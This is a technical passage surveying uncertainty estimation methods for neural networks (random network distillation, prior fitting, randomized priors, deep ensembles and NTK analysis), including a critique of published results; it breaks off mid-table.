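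Input scaling matters for any use of the method because the target's weights never change and so cannot adapt to the scale of the inputs. If the inputs are badly scaled, the target's output may hardly vary and so contain little information about them. Burda and colleagues therefore standardised each input dimension and clipped the result to between −5 and 5.

### The same random functions with every label set to zero

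Burda and colleagues also pointed out a close connection with randomized prior functions, where each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a random function $p$. If every training label is replaced with zero, training drives the trainable network towards $-p$ at the training inputs, so it learns to copy the random function with the sign reversed. At a new input, the member's output is the copying error. If the members' outputs average zero there, the mean of their squared copying errors is the variance of the ensemble.

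The posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does not depend on the labels, so they can all be replaced with zeros. The variation here comes from the random functions, unlike in the bootstrap.

This view also explains why one pair of networks can be enough. Each of the target's $k$ outputs can act as a separate ensemble member, with the hidden layers shared among them. A single squared Gaussian error is a noisy estimate of its own average, with a standard deviation 1.41 times the mean. Averaging over 512 independent errors would reduce this to 0.06 times the mean. In a real network the errors are not fully independent, so averaging helps less. The connection extends to ensembles without random priors. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that for infinitely wide networks the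 expected squared copying error matches the variance of a deep ensemble, up to a factor of two.

### Prior fitting as an uncertainty estimate

In *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek and colleagues took the copying error out of reinforcement learning and proposed it for ordinary prediction tasks. The user carries out these steps:

1. Draw $B$ networks $f_1,\dots,f_B$ with random weights and freeze them.
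2. For each $f_i$, train a predictor $h_i$ to minimise the squared difference between $h_i(x)$ and $f_i(x)$ over the training inputs.
3. At a new input $x$, compute the squared error of each predictor, averaged over its outputs. Call the mean of these errors $\hat\sigma^2_\mu(x)$ and their spread across the $B$ pairs $\hat v_\sigma(x)$.
4. Report the uncertainty

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \max\big(0,\; \hat\sigma^2_\mu(x) + \beta\,\hat v_\sigma(x) - \sigma_A^2\big).$$

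The constant $\beta$ sets how much the user adds to the estimate in case a few random networks have given too low an average by chance. It is not the prior scale of randomized prior functions. With only one pair there is no spread to compute, so the estimate uses only the error. The last term, $\sigma_A^2$, is the variance of any noise in the targets. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of that size, so this term is not epistemic.

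Suppose three predictors have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 at some input. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation, dividing by three, is 0.22. With $\beta = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.22 − 0.1 = 0.52.

These steps do not use the labels, so the method gives no predictions and the user needs a separate model for those. But the method can be added to an existing classifier without retraining it.

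Each predictor has the same architecture as the random network, plus extra layers that help it represent its target. Since the target network is itself a perfect predictor, a sufficiently powerful training method might find an exact copy, with zero error even on unfamiliar inputs. Burda and colleagues had already considered this objection and answered that ordinary gradient descent did not find such a copy on MNIST. Ciosek and colleagues offered a more general answer.

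### Why the error is not too small on average

Take a random function $f$ with a single output, drawn from a Gaussian process, and suppose there is no noise. The predictor $h$ trains on the values of $f$ at the training inputs and has no other information about $f$. Let $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ be the exact posterior mean and variance at a new input $x$, given the same training values. The squared copying error splits into three parts:

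$$(f-h)^2 = (f-\mu)^2 + 2(f-\mu)(\mu-h) + (\mu-h)^2 .$$

Now average over all the random functions that share these training values. By definition, the first part averages to $\sigma^2(x)$. In the middle part, $\mu - h$ is the same for all of these functions, because neither the posterior mean nor the predictor depends on anything except the training values. (If training is itself random, the argument applies to each possible run.) Since $f - \mu$ averages to zero, the middle part disappears. Averaging over the training values as well gives

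$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-h(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(x)-h(x))^2\big] .$$

The expected copying error equals the posterior variance plus the average squared gap between the predictor and the posterior mean. The squared gap cannot be negative, so the expected error is never below the posterior variance. Ciosek and colleagues call the estimate conservative in this sense.

A predictor usually cannot copy a random function perfectly, because many random functions have the same values at the training inputs but different values at $x$. The training values do not determine which of these functions is being copied, so a prediction at $x$ that is correct for one is wrong for another. The exception is a random function that the training values determine completely, such as a linear function with enough training inputs. The posterior variance is then zero everywhere, and a perfect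 copy is possible.

For the earlier example of a Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel and a single noise-free observation, the table compares the expected squared copying errors of three predictors at different distances from the observed point.

| Predictor | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Observed value everywhere | 0 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
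| Zero everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor in the first row is the posterior mean, so its error equals the posterior variance. The other two predictors generalise badly in different ways, and neither has a lower error than the first at any distance. At distance two, the error in the second row exceeds even the prior variance of 1.

The split into posterior variance and gap holds for any random function with finite variance, but applying it to real labels relies on the Gaussian assumption. The $\sigma^2(x)$ in the formula is the posterior variance after observing the random function's values, whereas a user wants the variance after observing the real labels. The two are equal for a Gaussian process with fixed kernel and noise. A network of ordinary width is only approximately Gaussian, so the result applies to an average over data that the random network might have generated, not necessarily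 to the dataset at hand.

### A slip in the finite-sample version

The result above is about an average over infinitely many random networks. For a finite number, Ciosek and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean. Let $v$ be an upper bound on the variance of $\hat\sigma^2_\mu(x)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\hat\sigma^2_\mu(x) + \sqrt{v/\delta} \;\ge\; \sigma^2(x).$$

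They define $v$ as a bound on the variance, so the $v/\sqrt{\delta}$ in their lemma should be $\sqrt{v/\delta}$. The printed version would be right if $v$ bounded the standard deviation.

The difference can be large. In the example above, take the best possible predictor at distance one and average over 20 random functions. The squared error of each has mean 0.63 and variance 0.80, so the average has variance 0.04. For 95% confidence, the correct margin is $\sqrt{0.04/0.05} = 0.89$, but the printed formula gives only 0.18. Chebyshev's inequality is very cautious because it makes almost no assumptions, and here the margin it requires is larger than the variance of 0.63 that it is supposed to protect. The slip does not change the result for expected errors. It also has no direct effect on the experiments, since users choose $\beta$ themselves rather than computing it from the lemma.

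### Why the error should shrink with data

An estimate can be conservative simply by being enormous, so Ciosek and colleagues also proved a concentration result. As the numbers of training inputs and random networks both go to infinity, the estimated uncertainty goes to zero with probability one. The proof needs three main assumptions, along with some technical conditions:

- Training succeeds however large the dataset is, in the sense that the average training error falls to the noise variance $\sigma_A^2$.
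- The predictors' outputs are bounded.
- The predictors are Lipschitz continuous with a fixed constant $L$, meaning that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance.

Suppose there is no noise, the random function and its predictor each change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the predictor is exact at a training input 0.01 away from a new input. Each function can change by at most 0.02 over that distance, so the copying error at the new input is at most 0.04, and its square is at most 0.0016. As training inputs fill a region, each point in it has a training input closer by, so the largest possible error falls.

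However, the constant must stay fixed as the dataset grows, and a network that has to fit more points may need to become steeper. The assumption about training is also demanding. If optimisation stalls, which is the fourth cause of error listed by Burda and colleagues, the estimate stays above zero even with unlimited data. The estimate would be no less conservative, but a user could no longer attribute the remaining uncertainty to missing data.

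The extra layers in the predictor matter mainly for this second result. The first holds for every predictor, good or bad.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The posterior variance in the theorem belongs to the Gaussian process that the random network defines. If that process describes the real problem poorly, the copying error can exceed this variance and still misstate the real uncertainty. A prior is not suitable just because it comes from a neural network. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) found that exact Bayesian inference, which is possible for infinitely wide networks, does not necessarily lead to good OOD detection. A perfect predictor, whose expected error equals the posterior variance, would have the same weakness.

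A predictor that always outputs zero also satisfies the guarantee, because its error never underestimates the posterior variance on average. But its expected error is the same at every distance in the table above, including at the observed point, so its error cannot be used to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

A predictor can be conservative and still rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.1 at a familiar input and 0.5 at an unfamiliar one. If the predictor matches the posterior mean at the unfamiliar input, but the squared gap between them is 0.6 at the familiar one, the expected error is 0.7 at the familiar input and 0.5 at the unfamiliar one. Neither error is below the posterior variance, yet the familiar input gets the higher uncertainty. Good OOD detection requires small errors on familiar inputs as well as large ones elsewhere. The concentration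 result guarantees small errors only in the limit of unlimited data, so the method's performance on real datasets has to be tested empirically.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Ciosek and colleagues trained their models on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used the other six classes and the house numbers of SVHN as OOD images. The table shows the range of AUROC values for their method and for deep ensembles with adversarial training, which also trains the networks on slightly perturbed copies of the images.

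| Method | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Prior fitting | 0.95–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Deep ensemble with adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.98–0.99 |

Without adversarial training, a single network scored only 0.82 to 0.88. Prior fitting therefore has a large advantage over a single plain classifier, but little or none over one trained adversarially. With ten networks, the adversarially trained ensemble scored higher on SVHN.

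Prior fitting must therefore have achieved its perfect score on the withheld CIFAR-10 classes. This is surprising, since new classes from the same dataset are usually the harder kind of OOD input to detect. It is even more surprising because prior fitting doesn't use labels. The random network and its predictor have no information about class boundaries, so the withheld images themselves must look different from the training images.

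Ciosek and colleagues used the same architecture and training for all methods. On the full training set, the predictors did not reach a training error near zero, so the conditions of the concentration result were not met. They therefore ran a second version with only 75 training images, on which the predictors could copy the random network almost exactly. There, prior fitting clearly beat the ensembles. They said this showed what the method can do when training converges, and accepted that training on so few images is not a realistic way to build a classifier.

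The two versions explain why the paper's abstract and conclusion differ. The abstract says that random priors "outperform deep ensembles in practice". In the conclusion, Ciosek and colleagues write that the two methods perform "similarly" in a typical setting and that random priors do better when the predictors reach near-zero training loss. The conclusion fits the numbers better. Adversarial training was an optional part of the original deep ensemble recipe, so the stronger ensemble is the natural one to compare against.

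### How fair the comparison was

Prior fitting and deep ensembles require different amounts of computation for the same stated number of networks. A deep ensemble of one is a single classifier that provides both the class predictions and the uncertainty, whereas prior fitting with one network requires a trained predictor, a fixed random network and a separate classifier.

The choice of uncertainty score may also have affected the result. Ciosek and colleagues scored the ensembles by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. This mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the copying error is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. They could have scored the ensembles of ten by the disagreement between members, which is not available for a single network. This might not have helped, since *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that on image datasets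 with little label noise, ensembles sometimes detect OOD inputs better by total uncertainty than by disagreement. The comparison would be more convincing with both scores.

"Calibration" has an unusual meaning in these experiments. A copying error is a squared distance between the outputs of two networks, not a probability, so it cannot be compared directly with how often predictions are right. Computing an ECE would require converting the errors into probabilities first. Ciosek and colleagues instead plotted accuracy against confidence, treating a low copying error as high confidence, and counted a steady rise as good calibration. The curves for random priors rose more steadily than those for ensembles.

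Prior fitting makes no class predictions, so its predictions were taken from another model. The height of its curve therefore depends largely on that model's accuracy, and only the shape reflects the copying error. Even the shape is hard to interpret, because the test images included the six withheld classes, on which every prediction is wrong. Suppose the other model is right on 90% of images from the four training classes, which make up 40% of the test set. Its overall accuracy is then 36%. An uncertainty score that perfectly separated the training classes from the withheld ones, but ranked images randomly within each group, would raise accuracy from 36% to 90% as the threshold tightened. The curve would look excellent, although the score would contain no information about which images from the training classes the model gets wrong.

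The copying error is poorly suited to finding such mistakes. If two classes overlap, more data will not separate them, and a network trained without labels cannot detect the overlap. With many similar training images, the copying error would be small in the overlapping region even if the labels were ambiguous. This is the right behaviour for epistemic uncertainty, but a user who wants calibrated probabilities on ordinary inputs must still get them from the classifier.

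The user must also choose the scale of the random network's starting weights. Ciosek and colleagues varied this scale and found that the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 task was fairly stable within about one order of magnitude. This suggests that a moderately wrong scale does little harm, but it does not show how to find the right range without OOD images. Someone using randomized prior functions can at least check which prior scale gives the best predictions on held-out labels. Prior fitting does not use labels, so held-out labels cannot help choose the scale unless the user also considers a classifier's mistakes. Choosing the scale by AUROC on the same OOD images used in the final comparison would make the method look better than it is, and the sensitivity test cannot rule out this advantage.

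### An independent test with blurred images

The most informative independent test is in *Novelty Detection via Blurring* (Choi and Chung, 2019), which used random network distillation as a baseline for OOD detection. Its networks were much larger than those Burda and colleagues had used. The target was the first 33 layers of a randomly initialized ResNet-34, a standard image classifier. The predictor had the same layers plus two more blocks, again giving it extra capacity. The results are averages over two random seeds.

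Besides CIFAR-10, they trained on TinyImageNet (photographs of objects in 200 classes), LSUN (scenes) and CelebA (celebrity faces), all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The third column below gives the AUROC of the plain copying error, and the last gives the AUROC of their modified version.

| Training images | OOD images | Copying error | With blurred copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.211 | 0.981 |
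| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| LSUN | SVHN | 0.190 | 0.986 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.410 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.963 |

An AUROC of 0.211 is much worse than chance. In almost four out of five random pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 photograph, the predictor copied the random network better on the house number, even though it had trained only on CIFAR-10. Reversing the score would give 0.789 on SVHN but would ruin the results on LSUN and TinyImageNet, and a user does not know in advance which kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

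Choi and Chung found that blurring images also lowers the copying error. When they removed the finest components of each CIFAR-10 test image, the average error fell from 5.63 to 5.19 (in units of $10^{-5}$). Adding random noise equal to 20% of the image's magnitude raised it to 6.44. So the error depends on how much fine detail an image contains as well as on how familiar it is. A plausible explanation is that a random network's output is easier to predict for smooth images, and that many house numbers are smoother than typical photographs. Treating unusually low errors as suspicious, along with unusually high ones, raised the AUROC on SVHN only slightly, to 0.411.

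Their remedy was to train the predictor to copy one random network on the original images and a second random network on blurred versions of them. At test time, the score is the error in copying the first network. Smooth images now tend to get high scores, because the predictor has learned to copy the second network on such images. This raised the AUROC on every pair in the table. In the main experiments, Choi and Chung chose the amount of blurring using 1,000 OOD images from each test set, an advantage a real user would not have. A version that sets the blur from the training images alone did about as well for CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.964 on SVHN and 0.987 and 0.988 on the other two sets. The improvement still comes from deciding beforehand what one kind of unfamiliar image looks like, which the plain copying error was supposed to make unnecessary.

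The result on SVHN is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of at least 0.95 that Ciosek and colleagues reported for the same dataset. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of training classes, the networks and the details of training, so neither refutes the other. But because the method's AUROC on one OOD dataset can be 0.2 or 0.95 depending on such details, it should be tested before it is used. Copying error has also failed in some work on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded experience.

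The two papers also differ on the effect of small datasets. Choi and Chung found that the plain copying error detected LSUN and TinyImageNet images less well as they reduced the number of CIFAR-10 training images, whereas prior fitting beat ensembles most clearly with only 75 training images. The difference may partly come from which images count as familiar. A predictor that has copied the random network almost exactly on 75 images will have a tiny error on those images and a larger one on nearly everything else, including new photographs of the same classes. Using those training images as the familiar ones would therefore give an AUROC close to 1 even if the predictor had learned nothing general about the four classes. Distinguishing OOD detection from memorisation requires familiar images that were not used in training, and Choi and Chung used such images throughout.

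## The case that ordinary ensembles need no added prior

Randomized prior functions and prior fitting both add randomness through an untrained network. A deep ensemble already gets randomness from its starting weights and the order of its training data, and many researchers think this is enough. In their view, an added random function solves a problem found mainly in toy examples and gives the user another setting to tune.

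### Different starting weights, different functions

In linear regression with a penalty on the weights, every member of a plain ensemble reaches the same solution. Neural network losses have many good solutions, so members that start from different weights can reach different ones. For example, let $f(x) = \sin(wx)$ be a model with one weight, trained on a single observation at $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $w = 0.52$ if it starts from $w = 1$, and at $w = 2.62$ if it starts from $w = 2$. Both solutions fit the observation exactly, and between them the squared error rises to 0.25. At $x = 2$ they predict 0.87 and −0.87, so the two members disagree away from the data without an added prior.

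The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the general form of this argument to Fort and colleagues. Networks trained from different random seeds end up in low-loss regions separated by high-loss barriers. Networks sampled from a single training run, or from near one solution, make similar predictions even when their weights are far apart. Many approximate Bayesian methods explore only one region, which would explain why ensembles tend to outperform them.

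However, this doesn't guarantee disagreement in the right places. If the two members in the example had started from $w = 1$ and $w = 1.2$, both would have ended at 0.52 and agreed everywhere.

Some researchers regard a deep ensemble as already Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* argues that the usual reasons for calling ensembles non-Bayesian would exclude almost every popular approximation in Bayesian deep learning. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles average over a posterior exactly if the prior is chosen using the data. The prior that makes the observed data most probable puts all its weight on the best-fitting networks. Since these all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and averaging the trained networks is averaging over the posterior. But this prior adds no separate assumption about unfamiliar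 inputs, which Osband and colleagues wanted a prior to supply.

### Results under dataset shift

The empirical case is stronger. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with six other methods under dataset shift, where the test inputs differ from the training data but usually still belong to the same classes. The tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths, as well as text, advertising and genomics data. The methods had similarly low calibration errors under mild distortion, but the ensembles had the lowest under strong distortion. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, though five networks gave most of the gain.

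Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence using held-out data, worked well on ordinary test images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. The ensembles generally led, but variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over the weights, did best on MNIST. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensembles under the heaviest shift. Lakshminarayanan, who had introduced deep ensembles, also co-wrote the study, so it was not a fully independent test.

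*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) used much of the same protocol with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Test | One network | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| ECE, most strongly distorted images | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

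The ensemble scored best in every row, but its ECE of 0.206 means its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average.

Both studies are good evidence that ensembles beat dropout and variational inference, but neither tested a random prior, so they don't show whether adding one would improve an ensemble. Choi and Chung independently tested the copying error, but not randomized prior functions.

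### Bootstrapping and the cost of a prior

Adding randomness doesn't always improve an ensemble. Bootstrapping made results worse for Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, possibly because each resample leaves out many examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the number of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. That finding concerns marginal predictions, and later tests of joint predictions gave less clear-cut results. It also isn't direct evidence against random priors, because a random function makes members differ without removing any of their training data.

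A random prior also has drawbacks. The user has to choose its scale, and in Osband and colleagues' exploration experiments a poor choice could stop the agent from learning. The trainable network also has to cancel the random function on familiar inputs, and any part it fails to cancel becomes prediction error. If the random functions have a typical size of 10 and training cancels 98% of each, every member has an extra error of about 0.2 on familiar inputs. Averaging ten members would reduce this to about 0.06 if their errors were independent, but an ensemble without priors would not have this error.

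Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also warned that priors chosen for convenience can give unreasonable uncertainty estimates. They added that ensembles can work better than Bayesian averaging when none of the candidate models is true, because Bayesian averaging assumes that one of them is true and gradually settles on the best one, whereas an ensemble combines several.

### Training randomness and data sampling

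Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure how much of a network's uncertainty comes from training randomness. They define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. To estimate it, they use a form of bootstrap that gives each training example a random weight rather than leaving some examples out, so every network still trains on all the data. They train several networks with different seeds on each reweighted dataset.

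Let $p(D,s)$ be the predicted class probabilities of a network trained on reweighted dataset $D$ with seed $s$, and let $H$ be entropy. Their estimate is the sum of two parts:

$$I_{\text{resampling}} = H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D,s}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p])\big],$$

$$I_{\text{seeds}} = \mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p]) - \mathbb{E}_s[H(p)]\big].$$

The resampling part measures how much seed-averaged predictions differ between datasets. The seed part measures how much networks trained on the same dataset disagree. An ordinary deep ensemble measures only the seed part, using the original dataset.

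Jain and Bates ran experiments on four tasks. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trained a small network on features that a pretrained model extracted from 900 images of skin lesions, and fine-tuned a small language model to sort news articles. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble of ten. The first two columns of numbers are the slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs, and the last is the rank correlation between the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty and the seed part.

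| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Training randomness outweighed data sampling in all four tasks, which may help explain why bootstrapping adds so little. Even so, an ordinary ensemble seems to capture only part of the uncertainty. A rough estimate of its share, the ensemble's slope divided by one plus the resampling slope, is 78% for CIFAR-10 but only 54% for the skin lesions, the smallest dataset.

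Jain and Bates prove that their full estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the model is correctly specified, that its parameters are identifiable and that training finds the best fit exactly. Under those conditions, the random seed should have no effect, yet in the experiments it had the largest effect. The theorem therefore gives only weak support for interpreting seed disagreement as Bayesian uncertainty. It also applies in the limit where the data outweigh the prior, so it cannot show whether a prior helps when data are scarce.

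This disagreement is also difficult to call epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that more data would reduce, but Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data.

### Exact inference can also miss unfamiliar inputs

Even a perfect posterior might not be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives the example of a prior containing only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, correct inference leaves no uncertainty anywhere, even at inputs unlike the training data, so its uncertainty is useless for OOD detection.

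For a Gaussian process, the result depends on the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere. Observations reduce this variance by an amount that Henning and colleagues compare to a kernel density estimate, which is large where data are dense and small where they are sparse. Uncertainty is therefore low near the data and high elsewhere, as OOD detection requires.

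Infinitely wide networks also define Gaussian processes, but their kernels need not behave this way. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. One example is a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a single input and no bias terms (the constants that networks usually add at each layer), scaled to have a prior variance of $x^2$. Its kernel is $k(x,x') = xx'$ when $x$ and $x'$ have the same sign and zero when they have opposite signs. The table compares the posterior variances after one noise-free observation at $x = 1$.

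| New input | Squared exponential kernel | ReLU network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 1 |

With the ReLU kernel, one observation at a positive input removes all uncertainty at every other positive input, however distant. Multiplying the corresponding network's input by ten multiplies its output by ten, so its value at 1 determines its value at 10.

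Adding a random function of the same kind would not help. If every member of an ensemble is the sum of two ReLU networks without biases, members that agree exactly at $x$ also agree at $10x$, which could be an image with every pixel value multiplied by ten.

Real networks usually have biases, so this is an extreme case. Henning and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a two-layer ReLU network fitted to two clusters of points. Its prior variance differed across inputs, its kernel did not reflect the distance between them, and its uncertainty matched the location of the data less well than the squared exponential kernel's did. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when the researchers sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method.

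In their longer paper, D'Angelo and Henning applied exact inference to pairs of MNIST digits, again with an infinitely wide ReLU network. They found a familiar digit with much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing from FashionMNIST. But they had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain picture, so the comparison doesn't show that such reversals are common. They also argued that papers that use OOD benchmarks to promote new approximate inference methods, including the one by Ciosek and colleagues, give the false impression that the true posterior is a good OOD detector.

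One reply is to choose a better prior. For example, D'Angelo and Henning showed that networks with cosine units can have a kernel close to the squared exponential, and the uncertainty of such a network followed the data well in two dimensions. They cautioned that the comparison with density estimation probably does not hold for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

A prior that improves OOD detection may make predictions worse. On data with a known periodic pattern, a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.029, against 0.014 with a periodic kernel. But the periodic kernel's uncertainty did not increase with distance from the data, because under the periodic prior, the pattern continues forever.

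Some evidence also suggests that Bayesian methods help when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores beat their non-Bayesian counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training examples. This shows that network priors can be useful in practice, but not that they are reliable in general.

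Henning and colleagues' objection also applies to ordinary ensembles, because their members' disagreement far from the data depends on how architecture and training lead them to extrapolate.

### Does disagreement add information?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, questioned whether disagreement between members is useful. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the first of two classes. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. Their averaged prediction, 0.7, has an uncertainty of 0.42, which is 0.08 higher because the networks disagree.

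Abe and colleagues confirmed that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images. They then compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average. In all ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and all three trained on ImageNet, the difference in disagreement shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the members' own uncertainty as a sign that an image was shifted.

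They also found that a larger single network could match an ensemble. An ensemble of four 18-layer networks and a single wider network had almost the same Brier score on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newly collected version of its test set (0.210). The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on a single small network for the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

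This is compatible with the results of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the width of their single networks and found no improvement under medium or strong distortion, because Abe and colleagues deliberately chose a network that matched the ensemble's performance. They acknowledge that finding such a network is not always easy, and that an ensemble is a simple way to improve a model.

The shifted images that Abe and colleagues used all belonged to the training classes, so their finding may not extend to unfamiliar classes or to datasets such as SVHN. The finding also doesn't rule out a benefit from an added prior. When they ran the same kind of check with exact Bayesian inference, the variance was higher on unfamiliar data even after they accounted for noise. An ordinary ensemble lacks this property. A well-chosen random function might provide it, but they did not test one.

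Ensembles can also fail because their members are nearly identical. BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing one set of weights among all members, each of which only rescales them. On SVHN, Zamyatin and colleagues measured a disagreement of 0.010 between BatchEnsemble's members, and its AUROC of 0.888 was no better than a single network's. The members of a deep ensemble, which were trained independently, remained distinct, with a disagreement of 0.277.

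Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached a more favourable conclusion on tabular and time-series data, where BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles. They created a shift in two regression datasets by leaving examples with extreme values out of the training data. On the Diabetes dataset, the deep ensemble's epistemic variance rose only from 0.000 to 0.001 under this shift. Its prediction errors hardly grew either, so a larger increase in uncertainty might not have been warranted.

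On the California dataset, the ensemble's epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.386 without any added prior. Its total variance averaged 0.417, but its mean squared error was about 0.03, so on average it greatly overstated its uncertainty. A few extreme inputs may account for much of that average. Still, a single network with no epistemic uncertainty was better calibrated on the shifted data. A random prior that widened the ensemble's spread further would probably have made its calibration worse.

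## Do ordinary ensembles understate uncertainty?

Experiments alone can't easily show whether an ensemble's members disagree enough, because nobody knows the correct amount of uncertainty for an unfamiliar image. For extremely wide networks, however, an ensemble's spread can be calculated exactly and compared with that of a Bayesian posterior. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) compared the two, found that ordinary ensembles have less variance than a natural posterior, and designed a fixed random function to supply the difference.

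### How a very wide network learns

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much training on one input changes a network's output at another. A gradient step that corrects an error at $x'$ moves each weight in proportion to the output's derivative with respect to that weight. The resulting change in the output at $x$ is proportional to

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x',\theta),$$

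the product of the two derivatives summed over all weights. If $\Theta(x,x')$ is large, correcting the output at $x'$ moves the output at $x$ a long way in the same direction. If it is zero, the output at $x$ stays where it was.

In a network of ordinary size, this kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that both effects vanish as the layers become infinitely wide, provided the weights are suitably scaled. Each weight then moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model. With very small gradient steps on the squared error, a network that starts as $f_0$ ends as

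$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and labels. The network keeps its random starting function and adds a correction, which spreads from the training inputs through the kernel.

This has the same form as Matheron's rule, with the untrained network as the prior draw. An ordinary ensemble therefore already contains random functions that act like priors. Training leaves these functions almost unchanged at inputs where the kernel between the input and every training example is close to zero.

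At infinite width, these starting functions are also the only source of disagreement. In *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) subtracted each network's starting output from its predictions and proved that infinitely wide networks then converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. An ensemble of them would therefore have no spread. The explanation that ensemble members disagree because they settle in different low-loss regions can therefore apply only to networks of finite width.

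### Two kernels where Bayes' rule has one

Matheron's rule gives a posterior sample only if the random draw and the correction have the same kernel. In a wide network, the kernels differ. The untrained network is a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $K$, the covariance of the network's outputs over random starting weights, but the correction uses $\Theta$.

The last layer contributes exactly $K$ to $\Theta$, and the earlier layers contribute the rest, $\Theta - K$. This is because a network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so its derivative with respect to each final weight is an activation, and summing the products of these activations gives $K$. Training adjusts all the layers, but the starting function has only the variance $K$.

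Take one training input and one test input, with the following kernel values:

| Kernel | Test with itself | Test with training | Training with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
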